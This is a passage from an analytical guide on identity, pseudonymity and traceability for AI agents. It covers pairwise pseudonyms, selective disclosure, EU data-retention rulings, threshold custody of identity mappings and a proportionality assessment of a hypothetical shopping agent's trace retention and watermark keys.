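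The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents inside organisations. At least at first, the project would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a shop has to worry about. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for November, still described the project as planned. NIST also published a set of design principles in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

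*AI Identity* (2026) reviewed the field in April and found no technical standard that covered the whole life of a delegation. A deployer that advertises "standards-based agent identity" may therefore mean anything from a signed web request to a permanent number for each user, and the assessor has to find out which.

### Pseudonyms and proofs of a single fact

A deployer can create pairwise pseudonyms by putting a secret key, the user's account number and the name of the service through a keyed hash function, which always produces the same code for that user at that service. A customer might be 9c41 at one shop and 27fe at another. Each shop can recognise the customer when they return. The deployer can link the two codes because it holds the secret key, but the shops can't link them without it.

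Sometimes a service doesn't need to recognise the customer. A wine shop, for example, may need to know only that the buyer is over 18. With selective disclosure, the buyer's agent proves that one fact and keeps the rest hidden. In one method, a trusted organisation, such as a bank, checks the buyer's documents and makes a separate hash of each fact, mixed with a random number. It signs the list of hashes and gives it to the agent. The agent shows the wine shop the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the random number for that fact. The shop recomputes the hash and finds it on the list. It can't work out the buyer's name or address from the other hashes because it doesn't have their random numbers.

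If the agent shows the same signed list to the wine shop and a pharmacy, the two shops can compare lists and tell that they have the same customer. To prevent this, the bank could issue many lists and have the agent use each one only once. The agent could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a signed credential contains the fact without showing the credential itself. Each proof is different, so the shops cannot match them.

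South considers such proofs promising but says that fitting them into existing standards and regulations remains a significant challenge. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) likewise warns that anonymous credentials disrupt established ways of working. For example, a shop whose refund form asks for a customer number would have to change the form to accept an order number instead.

### Matching pseudonyms by behaviour

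Even with pairwise pseudonyms, services can still compare what customers do. Suppose two online supermarkets want to pool their records. The first delivers to lockers and knows each customer only by a pseudonym. The second delivers to people's homes and has the names of 2 million users. A customer of the first supermarket collects orders in a particular city, usually orders between 7 and 8 in the morning, and regularly buys both gluten-free bread and rabbit feed. If the customer also uses the second supermarket in the same way, the two companies can look for a match:

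- One user in 50 lives in that city, which leaves 40,000.
- One in 24 usually orders in that hour, which leaves about 1,667.
- One in 1,000 has that purchase pattern, which leaves about 1.67.

If the three details are independent, this combination would fit an average of about 1.67 of the 2 million users by chance, in addition to the customer the supermarkets are looking for. If the supermarkets picked one of the matching names at random, they would be right about 49% of the time. Adding the day of the week on which the customer orders, which one in seven users would share, would raise that to about 89%.

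A guess that is right half the time would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of fraud, but it is good enough for sending advertisements and could help a violent former partner find someone's home.

The details may not be independent. If the purchase pattern were buying a local football club's merchandise, half of the 2,000 people with that pattern might live in the club's city. About 42 of them would also match on the hour, so the customer would be much harder to pick out. Other details can narrow the search more than this calculation suggests, since far fewer than one person in 24 usually orders groceries at four in the morning.

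A deployer can remove some of these clues. People tend to shop at regular times, but an agent can send routine orders at random times. The supermarkets could then no longer use the hour to link accounts, and about 40 users would fit by chance instead of 1.67. But the deployer can't hide the purchases from the shop that sells them, and a shared card number, phone number or delivery address would link the accounts without any calculation. When a deployer offers pairwise pseudonyms, the assessor should ask for a complete sample request and check every other field that two services could compare.

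### Copies, short-lived agents and sub-agents

Giving each agent its own identifier assumes that agents exist one at a time and last for years, as people and cars do, but software agents often don't. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same model weights and version number. Those details identify only a group, so they are useful for finding everyone affected by a faulty release but can't show which agent made a particular purchase.

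Chan, Kolt and colleagues assign identifiers to instances, each of which is roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system. If a user reopens a saved session, the instance keeps its identifier, because earlier exchanges may explain its later behavior. If the user goes back to an earlier point and continues in two directions, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original. A user can easily avoid these links by copying the text of an old session into a new one. To detect this, the deployer would have to compare the contents of users' sessions, which is itself a serious intrusion.

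Many agents exist for only a few minutes. Giving each one a new identifier protects the user from tracking, but the identifier is useless in a later dispute unless someone records which account it belonged to. In its concept paper, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. For most consumer purchases, a temporary identifier would be enough if the deployer kept that record until the refund period ended.

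Sub-agents create a different problem. In the Chinese system, those that use the same connecting software as their parent also share its secret key, so their signatures are identical. An investigator can trace an act to the group but not to the sub-agent that carried it out. This hardly matters for a refund, because the same person is responsible for the whole group, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to know which sub-agent misread the date. Giving every sub-agent its own key would fix this, and the deployer can keep those keys in its internal trace because the shop doesn't need to see them.

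Most of these difficulties disappear if the business receives an identifier for the task and the responsible company instead of one for the agent. If a travel task uses six agents and two of them are copies, the hotel still needs only one reference for its booking. The deployer can look up which agent did what. When the agents belong to different companies, each company has to record which one gave it the job, or the task can't be traced past the first handover.

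### Whether agents may be anonymous

Companies that sell identity software generally want every agent tied to a verified person or organisation. The best argument for this is that someone must be answerable when an agent causes harm. A victim may have a complete record of what an anonymous agent did and still have nobody to sue. Blocking the agent doesn't help much, because its owner can start another in seconds. He et al. argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive limits are useful, but that a legal remedy requires a reliable way to trace the agent to a specific person or organisation.

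That argument is strongest for agents that people run on their own devices, as they do in the Chinese system. If a company runs the agent, a victim can already complain to the company or sue it, and may not need the user's name. The rule would also catch fewer criminals than its supporters might hope. Systems that require real names tend to create a market in verified accounts, and He and colleagues expect theirs to do the same. Someone who rents a stranger's verified identity can run a scam while the records point to the stranger.

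Identifiers can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Services might use them to rank users and refuse those who resemble past fraudsters. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that leaked activity records could help attackers find valuable targets. People who run their own agents could be locked out of services that accept only agents from large companies. South describes the possibility of a two-tiered web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Someone reading about a medical condition through an agent might then have to give up the anonymity they would have had in an ordinary browser.

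Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments with identifiers, and say that agents without them should still be able to use services. A website could, for example, limit the number of requests it accepts from unidentified agents. The main difference between agents and human visitors is that one person can run thousands of agents at once, and a limit on requests deals with this without requiring anyone's name.

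The case for banning anonymous agents altogether is therefore weak, but some acts, such as making large payments, can do enough harm to justify requiring a traceable identity. Banks already have to verify their customers, so they would only need to also record which agent made the payment and on whose authority. If the rule applied only to single payments above £10,000, someone could avoid it by sending two payments of £6,000, so banks should add up payments from the same account over a set period.

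Contacting large numbers of strangers is another example, because many scams begin that way. An agent that makes a thousand calls a day should have a traceable identity, while one that phones a single restaurant to book a table needs only a deployer certificate. The telephone company can count the calls without recording what anyone said. Agents that control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, also need a traceable identity, since a single act could affect thousands of people.

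Even for these acts, the request doesn't have to include the name. Someone who gets a scam call needs a code to report, and the telephone company needs to know that the code is linked to a verified person, but neither has to know who that person is. For reading public web pages, comparing prices and making ordinary purchases, services can rely on a deployer certificate, an order number and a limit on requests.

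## Controlling who may link records to people

Pseudonyms, watermark keys and trace numbers don't name anyone until someone looks them up in a record that connects them to people. An assessor most needs to protect this record, called the mapping. Thieves who copy a shop's sales records learn what customer 9c41 bought. If they also copy the deployer's mapping, they learn who 9c41 is and can identify the customers in pseudonymous records that leaked from other shops years ago. New pseudonyms would protect later purchases but not the ones in leaked records.

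A deployer that computes pairwise pseudonyms from a secret key can recreate the mapping at any time by hashing every account number again, so the key needs the same protection as a stored mapping table. So do backups and any customer-service screen that shows a name beside a pseudonym.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design in which a third-party registry, rather than the deployer, links an agent's pseudonyms to the person or company it acts for. A neutral organisation can hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it, in whole or in part, only through due process of law after the agent has caused harm. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 and is still an outline. Businesses could also trace an agent by sending the registry requests "as necessary", but the proposal doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. European judges have been working on a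 similar question about telephone and internet records since 2014.

### What the EU's highest court has allowed

An EU directive of 2006 made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid. The court accepted that the records helped the police fight serious crime. But they could also reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and the directive covered practically the whole European population, including people without even a remote connection to crime. The directive also set no limit on how many officials could consult the records, and didn't require a court or independent body to give approval before officials got access.

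The Court treated keeping the records and official access to them as separate interferences with privacy. An assessor should likewise ask for one justification for having the mapping and another for each kind of lookup.

The Court considered similar laws in Sweden and the United Kingdom in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016). It ruled that a country may not require general and indiscriminate retention of all traffic and location data to fight crime. Targeted retention is allowed, for example in an area where objective evidence shows a high risk of serious crime. Targeting by area would work poorly for AI agents, because an agent's location reveals little about its owner. The nearest equivalent is to keep the mapping only for agents that do high-risk things.

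The same judgment set conditions for access. In general, the authorities may access data only to investigate a serious crime, only about someone they suspect of involvement, and only after a court or independent body approves a reasoned request. They must tell the people affected once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation. The companies must store the data in the EU and destroy it irreversibly when the retention period ends.

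Several governments worried that they had lost a tool they needed. In 2020 the Court kept the general ban but listed exceptions, which its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) summarises:

- **All traffic and location data.** A country facing a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security may order general retention for a limited period. A court or independent body must be able to review the order.
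- **IP addresses.** A country may require companies to keep the address that each communication came from (a number that identifies an internet connection), for no longer than strictly necessary.
- **Names and other identity details.** Companies may have to keep these for all customers, with no specific time limit.
- **Data about to expire.** Companies may have to preserve existing records when a serious crime comes to light, much like a hold on deletion in a dispute.

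The Court was more lenient about names and IP addresses because they reveal much less about someone's life than a list of calls and locations. That is true only as long as nobody joins them to other records. A list of a deployer's customers is fairly harmless by itself, but joining it to the agents' traces creates a running record of what each customer does.

These rulings concern laws that force companies to keep data, so they don't directly govern a deployer that chooses to keep links between records and users. But in 2020 the Court also rejected laws that make hosting services retain their users' personal data indiscriminately. A law requiring every AI deployer to keep these links for every user would probably face the same challenge.

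### From serious crime to film downloads

Records linked to people for one purpose can later be used for a broader one, as happened in France. The 2006 directive made internet companies keep the name and address behind each IP address, for the stated purpose of fighting serious crime. In 2010, a French decree put the same kind of record to use against a much less serious offence. Copyright holders' organisations collected the IP addresses of people who seemed to be sharing films and music illegally. A public agency called Hadopi, whose work the regulator Arcom has since taken over, had internet companies link these addresses to names, as the Conseil d'État explains in *Protecting copyright from piracy*. Hadopi then sent warnings, and could refer people to prosecutors if they continued.

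After the 2020 ruling, French legislators understood EU law to prohibit identifying internet users for minor offences, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright versus privacy*. The Court disagreed in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), a case the French digital rights group of that name brought against the decree. It accepted identifying people suspected of copyright offences, partly because an IP address may be the only lead in an online offence.

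The Court's conditions require companies to keep names, IP addresses and other traffic data in "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody can combine them into a profile. Officials may use an address only to identify a suspect and take action against them, and may not track which websites the person visits. An independent body must test the system regularly. The agency can send its early warnings without prior review, but once someone is a repeat offender, a court or independent body must approve any further linking of their name to the titles of the works, and software can't make that decision alone. A list of twenty film titles might reveal a person's religion or sexuality, even though one title reveals little.

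This was function creep, but it happened by public decree and no official secretly broke the rules. The number of cases also weakened the safeguards. According to eucrim's *Spotlight ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*, the French court that referred the case considered prior review nearly impracticable because the agency collected so much identity data each year. A judge can review a few hundred requests about serious fraud, but once the same mapping is also used for petty cases, the number of those cases becomes a reason not to review them.

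La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) condemned the ruling for allowing mass, automated access to identities for petty purposes. The group had lost the case, and its account gives little weight to the conditions, but it was right to doubt that France met them. In April 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the internet companies' storage lacked the required separation, as EDRi's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026) reports. Torregano's *The Council of State Overturns the « Graduated Response »* (2026) reports that the court ordered the government to require separate storage, and to require independent review before the agency matches anyone's details a third time.

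Arcom has kept much of its power. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the agency can still match names with titles to send first and second warnings. If someone reports a serious counterfeiting offence, it can also request a name without checking whether the company stored the data lawfully.

Technical separation may soon justify keeping much more data. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed in a Belgian case that countries could require general retention of all traffic and location data if the separation was genuine and the retention strictly necessary. He thinks the Belgian law should fail because it doesn't require such separation and lets companies decide some of what they keep and for how long. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) notes that his opinion isn't binding and that the judges had yet to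 rule. If they agree with him, more will depend on who can undo the separation.

### A procedure for opening the mapping

Suppose twelve people each pay £80 for concert tickets that don't exist. The seller is an AI agent that the marketplace knows only as 9c41, and the police want the name of the person behind it. The table sets out a procedure based largely on the conditions in the European rulings.

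| Step | In this case | What it prevents | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A named detective, through one police office | Lookups out of curiosity, and impostors | Sending a request from a hacked police email account |
| Ground and evidence | Suspected fraud, with the complaints and payment records | Searching for suspects among all customers | Citing "online fraud" and asking for every ticket seller |
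| Who decides | A judge | Police approving their own requests | Calling routine requests urgent |
| What the custodian discloses | The name and contact details behind 9c41 | A profile of the seller's other activity | Making ten small requests that add up to one |
| When access ends | After one lookup | Further searches once the case closes | Keeping a copy of the key or the answer |
| When the person learns of it | Within 90 days, unless the judge extends the delay | Mistakes that nobody discovers | Renewing the delay indefinitely |
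| How they contest it | By asking a court to review the request and order deletion | Unlawful disclosures that stand unchallenged | Withholding the request, so that they can't answer it |

A broad request is easiest to spot if the judge's approval has to state how many people the request will identify. If 3,000 agents sold tickets on the marketplace that month, a request for all of them would expose 2,999 other sellers to find one. For a series of small requests, the custodian can add up the numbers approved in a case and return to the judge when the total passes the original figure.

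Urgent cases are harder to control. The Court of Justice allows the police to skip prior approval in a genuine emergency, and a kidnapping can't wait for a hearing. The custodian could answer an urgent request immediately and send the request to the judge within two days. If the judge finds that the request wasn't urgent or wasn't justified, the police would have to delete the name. Publishing the share of requests that each police force marks as urgent would show which forces overuse the exception.

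If the custodian gives the police a tool, such as a watermark detector with its list of keys, they may be able to keep using it after the investigation ends. The custodian can prevent this by doing the lookup itself and returning only a name, so that the police never hold the keys. It still can't make the police delete the name from their files, so an outside inspector has to check that they do.

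The custodian should notify the account holder automatically unless a judge delays the notice. If the police had to send it, a forgotten notice would look the same as a lawful delay. Notice matters even when the police had good grounds. The person behind 9c41 may have had their identity stolen, and without notice might learn about the fraud only when officers arrive.

A successful challenge may not keep the evidence out of court. Under the 2020 rulings, national law mainly determines whether a criminal court can use evidence from unlawful retention, but EU law requires judges to disregard it when the accused can't comment on it effectively. An assessor therefore shouldn't count on courts to punish misuse by excluding evidence. The approval could instead specify the consequences of an unlawful lookup, such as deletion of the name, compensation, and suspension of the office that made the request.

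The twelve buyers may not need the seller's name. The marketplace could refund them, or the custodian could forward their claim to the account holder without telling them who the holder is. If the holder ignores the claim, the buyers would have a better case for asking a judge to disclose the name.

### Splitting the mapping among several custodians

This procedure protects nobody if one employee can bypass it and open the mapping. Threshold custody reduces that risk by encrypting the mapping and splitting the key among several custodians, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt it. For the ticket marketplace, the custodians might be a court office, a consumer association and a data trust. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts as a way for users or their accountable representatives to decide how others use their data.

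The usual way to split a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it:

1. A computer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a random slope. If the slope is 3, the height of the line at any point x is 7 + 3x.
2. It gives each custodian one point on the line, here (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), and then deletes the line and the key.
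3. A custodian with only the point (1, 10) learns nothing, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere.
4. Two custodians together can draw the line. Between (1, 10) and (3, 16) it rises by 6 over 2 steps, so the slope is 3, and it crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7.

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three custodians, the computer would draw a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

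Once the key is put back together, anyone who sees it can open the whole mapping from then on. An assessor should ask instead for threshold decryption, a related technique that avoids this problem. Each custodian uses its share on a single encrypted entry, such as the one for 9c41, and the combined results reveal only that entry.

To see how much threshold custody helps, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any one custodian in a year, and that these chances are independent. With a single custodian, the risk of an unauthorised opening is 5%. With a two-of-three scheme, the attacker has to compromise exactly two custodians or all three:

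3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

Splitting the key can also make lawful openings more reliable. If each custodian is independently unavailable 10% of the time, the chance that at least two can respond is:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, or 97.2%

The next table compares other arrangements under the same assumptions.

| Custodians needed | Risk of unauthorised opening | Chance that a lawful opening works |
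|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 99.1% |

Requiring all three is very secure, but more than a quarter of lawful requests would fail at the first attempt. Requiring three of five does better than two of three on both measures. But it costs more, and it may be hard to find five organisations that are each as careful as assumed in these figures.

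The figures depend heavily on the custodians being independent. If all three use the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and if they use the same cloud company, one outage could stop them all from responding. A government that can give orders to all three is a bigger problem. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it forces them to open the mapping during the year. The total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, which is almost four times the original figure. Adding more custodians in the same country cannot reduce the risk below 2%, and if the government is certain to give the order, splitting the key provides no protection.

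Placing the custodians in three countries helps because a government could then directly compel only one of them. It might still get a second share through a treaty, or by threatening relatives of a custodian's staff. Lawful requests would take longer, because a detective would need cooperation from abroad even to identify someone who sold fake tickets for £80.

Threshold custody also can't protect a mapping if someone else has a copy. While the ticket seller's account is active, the deployer needs its own copy to run the service and handle complaints, and an attacker would target that copy first. Splitting the key is most useful after the complaint period, when the deployer can delete its copy so that only the custodians have one. Even then, a court could order the deployer to stop deleting data, as happened to OpenAI.

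### When the government is the threat

All of these safeguards depend on independent judges and on officials who obey them. *Critique and Extension of the "IDs for AI Systems" proposal* objects that very few people live under such conditions. It estimates that 7% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies and 53% under authoritarian governments. For everyone outside liberal democracies, it argues, identifiers for AI agents would create "a hyper-powerful surveillance infrastructure".

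A registry like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose could record who is responsible for an agent without inspecting the agent's memory. The essay is too pessimistic about such a registry when it assumes that whoever issues identifiers must inspect everything an agent knows, including its user's illnesses and relationships, to certify that the agent is safe. But the objection still holds, because secret police who already have a forum's records need only the name behind a pseudonym to arrest the person who posted.

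Scammers can also use unaccountable agents to rob pensioners in authoritarian countries, and Hadfield and colleagues point out that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. But linking an agent to a person helps victims only if the courts are fair and the authorities are willing to use the link on the victims' behalf. The government can misuse the link even without fair courts. For example, the police may identify a protester within an hour but take no interest in a scam run by a minister's cousin.

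The essay proposes requiring identifiers only for agents that businesses and governments run. Personal agents would carry just a user ID and perhaps the model version, and disclosing personal data would require a court order. Limiting the requirement to organisations makes sense because a victim needs to know which company to complain to, and companies usually have to register anyway. The rule for personal agents has the same weakness that the essay criticises in other proposals, since a user ID itself links records to a person and a court order offers little protection where the government controls the courts.

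The only dependable protection against a hostile government is for the link not to exist. Before approving a mapping, the assessor should list every government that could compel the custodians, the deployer or their staff, and ask what the worst of them would do with the mapping. The list has to cover the whole retention period, because a mapping kept for ten years will probably outlast the government in office when the assessor approved it.

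This usually counts against keeping a lasting link for personal agents doing ordinary tasks. The deployer can destroy the mapping once the refund period ends, without sending a copy to custodians. Large payments are different, because a record of the agent gives a government little it couldn't already get from the bank.

Agents that contact thousands of strangers are the hardest case. Making them traceable would create a new link between records and people, and activists may need to reach as many people as scammers do. In a country where the assessor expects abuse, the deployer could ask for a deposit instead of a name. A deposit of £1,000 would have repaid all twelve ticket buyers, who lost £960 between them, without anyone learning who 9c41 was. It wouldn't stop a scammer who expected to make more than that, and some honest users couldn't afford it.

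## Reaching a verdict in a full worked case

An assessor who has stated the purpose, tested the information flows and heard the objections still has to decide. Judges face a similar decision when a government limits a right for a good reason, and in many countries they use the proportionality test. They developed it for governments, but its questions also work for a company's tool.

### Four questions in order

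The British version owes much to a Canadian case of 1986, *R v Oakes*, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). The UK Supreme Court confirmed a four-part form in July 2025, which Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) sets out. For a transparency tool, the questions are:

1. Is the purpose legitimate, and important enough to justify limiting someone's privacy?
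2. Does the tool serve that purpose?
3. Would a less intrusive tool do as well?
4. Does the gain justify the harm that remains?

The order of the steps matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, tells them to stop if a less intrusive measure would work (EDPS, 2019). Even an important purpose can't justify a tool that collects more than it needs.

Two cases in the guidelines show how judges apply the questions. In Hungary, a psychologist had reported on whether an asylum seeker was gay. The EU's Court of Justice said in 2018 that such a report could be suitable only if its methods were reliable, and that one based on personality tests was of limited use at best. In Spain, police investigating the theft of a wallet and a phone wanted the names of people who had used SIM cards in the stolen phone over 12 days. The theft wasn't especially serious,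 but the Court didn't require a serious crime because the names revealed so little about anyone's life.

Judges can also disagree about how far to trust the party that wants the measure. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a British citizen challenged sanctions that froze his assets worldwide over his links to Russia's elite. Most of the Supreme Court's judges accepted that the sanctions plausibly helped restrain Russia, and gave ministers wide latitude on national security. Lord Leggatt dissented, seeing no rational connection between freezing this man's assets and restraining Russia. He thought judges were abdicating their responsibility if they let the government decide what was fair.

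An assessor should side with Leggatt on that last point. A deployer knows its own system best, so its engineering evidence deserves respect. But its opinion about whether the intrusion is fair deserves much less, because the deployer isn't responsible to the public as a minister is, and it may profit from the records.

### Findings that rule a design out

Some findings end the assessment, and others only count for or against a design. The table shows where the earlier work enters.

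| Finding | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody can name a forum or a possible consequence | Reject, because the tool has no accountability purpose |
| An information flow breaches a norm, and the evaluation doesn't justify the breach | Remove the flow or reject the design |
| Someone gives a credible account of serious danger | Reject until a redesign removes the danger |
| The people affected have no means of challenging misuse | Reject |
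| A less intrusive tool does as well | Reject, and use the other tool |
| The tool costs money or makes some users mildly uncomfortable | Weigh against the gain |
| A flow conforms to existing norms | Continue, because the amount and duration still need justifying |

Scoring everything would be a mistake. Suppose a design exposes 20 people to violence and saves 2 million users a little time, worth one point per user. Even if the assessor subtracts 10,000 points for each person in danger, the total is still 1.8 million points in favour.

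European law has a similar limit. Under the EDPS guidelines, a measure that empties a right of its basic content is unlawful, however large its benefits.

### Balancing without a common scale

The last question attracts the most criticism, because privacy and accountability have no common unit. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed rating the intrusion and the gain as light, moderate or serious, scoring them 1, 2 or 4, and dividing the intrusion's score by the gain's. A serious intrusion for a light gain gives 4 ÷ 1 = 4. If the result is above 1, the right should prevail. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and lawmakers may choose. The formula doesn't help with the hard part, which is deciding whether an intrusion is "serious".

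Francisco Urbina would abandon the proportionality test. According to *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, he wants courts to define constitutional rights narrowly and never let a government limit them. Mathews (2021) reviewed Urbina's book and found its case against proportionality unconvincing.

Absolute rules work well for dangers that rule a design out. Other cases still require comparison. A rule such as "no traces after 90 days" would spare a judge from balancing, but whoever chose the number 90 must have compared the benefits and harms of other limits, such as 30 days and a year.

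A better reply is that balancing doesn't require a scale. Möller, in *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, argues that balancing privacy and security means developing a moral argument about how much of each to protect. On this view, the assessor owes people reasons they can dispute, and a score can't replace those reasons. Figures still help. In a debate on whether cost-benefit analysis should replace proportionality, defenders of cost-benefit analysis wrote in I-CONnect's *Cost Benefit Reasoning versus Proportionality* that "quantification is never required but is usually helpful".

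The philosopher Ruth Chang has shown that two options can be comparable without the comparison settling the choice. Suppose an assessor can't decide between keeping traces for 30 days and for 90. If the two were equally good, one more incident solved at 90 days would settle it. For most people it wouldn't, so the options aren't equal, even though neither is better. Chang calls such options "on a par". An assessor may choose either and should admit that the reasons don't favor one over the other. This happens when options are close, so it doesn't justify indecision when one option has far greater drawbacks and only a tiny added benefit.

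### The agent and its proposals

A hypothetical company runs an agent that buys household goods and books hairdressers, garages and restaurants for 2 million users. It doesn't make medical bookings. Each year there are 400 incidents: 340 wrong purchases or bookings, 50 frauds by users against shops, and 10 cases in which someone uses the agent to write a fake review or a threat, then posts it elsewhere.

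The company proposes to keep full traces for 365 days, give each user one persistent identifier that every shop can see, and give each account its own watermark key. It says the records will help an ombudsman decide refunds, a consumer regulator investigate faults, and the police find fraudsters, all of which are legitimate purposes. It also wants to "improve product recommendations", but the assessor strikes out that purpose because it involves no forum or consequence.

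The ban on other uses must be in a document that binds the company. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) describes EU proposals against tax fraud in online shopping that stated their purposes only in the introductory recitals. The EDPS wanted the purposes in the operative text, partly to prevent anyone from using the data to control consumers' purchase habits. A deployer should likewise put its limits in the user contract, because the deployer can edit a help page without telling users.

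### How long to keep the traces

Users report 90% of incidents within 30 days, 97% within 90 days and all of them within 365. In the table, a user-day is one day of one user's traces stored by the company.

| Retention period | Incidents reported in time | User-days in the store | Added user-days per added incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 360 | 60 million | 167,000 |
| 90 days | 388 | 180 million | 4.3 million |
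| 365 days | 400 | 730 million | 45.8 million |

Keeping records for 365 days instead of 90 covers 12 more incidents and adds 550 million user-days of stored data. Each of those incidents requires storing nearly 11 times as many user-days as each one gained by moving from 30 days to 90. A thief or someone with a court order could also obtain a full year of a person's shopping and appointments, rather than 90 days.

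Whether a 90-day period that misses 12 incidents "does as well" depends on the wording of the test. UK Human Rights Blog reports that in 2013 Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure would avoid "unacceptably compromising" the objective. Public Law for Everyone quotes a 2025 version that omits "unacceptably". On a strict reading of that version, the 365-day proposal proceeds to the final question if the shorter period misses even one incident, so the assessor should be ready to answer that question.

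The intrusion is serious. The EDPS lists criteria for a serious interference, including large-scale processing, sensitive data, and the ability to monitor people's behaviour or draw precise conclusions about their private lives. As a rule of thumb, it considers an interference probably serious if the processing meets two or more of these criteria. A year of traces for 2 million people meets at least three, even without medical bookings.

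The gain is small because the company can get most of it by keeping only a short record of each purchase or booking for 365 days. That record would be enough to settle who should pay in nearly all of the late cases. The company would lose the explanation of why the agent went wrong in those cases, but it would still have up to 388 incidents a year to learn from.

It can also put a hold on deletion once someone reports an incident. If each hold preserves seven days of one user's traces, and all 388 holds last a year, the store grows by 2,716 user-days. The 365-day proposal would add about 200,000 times as many user-days.

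These figures have weaknesses:

- **The late incidents may be unusual.** Suppose the agent accepts free trials that become paid subscriptions a year later. None of the early reports would reveal that fault. The company could keep a random sample of 2,000 users' traces, without names, for the full year, which adds 550,000 user-days. If the fault affected 5,000 users, about five would be in the sample. A fault that affected only 12 people would probably escape it.
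- **The company supplied the reporting times.** If it stops accepting complaints after a year, "all within 365 days" is true by definition. But there would have to be about 128 late incidents a year, instead of 12, before the longer period cost as little per incident as the step from 30 days to 90.
- **A user-day is a crude measure.** A day spent buying toothpaste counts the same as a day spent looking for a divorce lawyer.

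The choice between 30 and 90 days is much closer. The longer period covers 28 more incidents but triples the amount of data stored. The company could sensibly divide the trace, since the EDPS wants different retention periods for different types of data. It could delete the agent's intermediate reasoning and the pages the agent browsed after 30 days, and keep the requests the agent sent to shops for 90. Another assessor could reasonably choose 30 days for everything.

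The verdict is to accept with limits. The company may keep traces for at most 90 days, with the shorter period applying to browsing and reasoning. Users and the ombudsman can trigger holds. The company may also keep a short purchase record for a year.

### The identifier and the watermark keys

A persistent identifier would help a shop recognise a fraudster who had cheated another shop, but the company can already do this from its own records. If three shops report fraudulent orders by order number, the company can see that one account placed all three and suspend it. A certificate naming the company, plus an order number, therefore protects shops from fraud nearly as well, without letting them track 2 million honest customers. Shops that want to recognise returning customers can receive pairwise pseudonyms.

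The identifier does have one advantage, which is that shops wouldn't depend on the company to act. An agreement to investigate shops' reports within two days, with an outside body checking that it does, would meet most of that concern. People in hiding also have a credible fear that someone could use the identifier to find them, which rules it out by itself. **Verdict: reject.**

The watermark keys could help only in the ten cases a year in which text turns up outside the service. If users and victims report these as quickly as other incidents, the company will still have its traces in nine or ten of them, and can search the traces for the passage and return one matching account. On average, 3% of the ten reports, or 0.3 a year, would arrive too late for this. The keys would help in those, which is about one more case every three years, provided that nobody had rewritten the text.

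In exchange, everything that 2 million people wrote with the agent could identify their accounts for as long as the key list existed. A search of so many keys could also accuse strangers, and as Aremu and colleagues warn, an authority could keep using the keys after its investigation ended. One shared key would still show that a review came from the company's agent. **Verdict: reject, and use a shared key.**

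### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of this table changes one fact and leaves the rest of the case as it was.

| Changed fact | Traces | Persistent identifier | Watermark keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept for 90 days | Reject | Reject |
| The agent books medical appointments | Accept for 30 days, without symptoms | Reject | Reject |
| Employers provide the agent to staff | Accept for 90 days, closed to managers | Accept one per company | Accept one per large company |
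| A rare purchase could help to kill people | Accept for 365 days, for those purchases only | Reject | Reject |
| The government controls the courts | Reject | Reject | Reject |

If the agent booked medical appointments, mistakes could do more damage, but the traces would also contain information about users' illnesses. The short record, with the clinic and the date requested, is enough to show that the agent booked the wrong day, and an engineer rarely needs the symptoms. This strengthens the case for the shorter retention period. The company should also store medical entries where its shopping services can't access them.

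**Workplace use.** An employer may check what its staff buy with its money, so its auditors can see the purchase records. Managers shouldn't see how long each task took, because employees would start working to shorten those times and can't easily refuse the tool. With a public identifier for the whole company, a shop knows whom to invoice and learns little about any employee. A watermark key shared by thousands of colleagues also reveals little about any one of them. Identifiers or keys for individual employees would fail for the same reasons as before.

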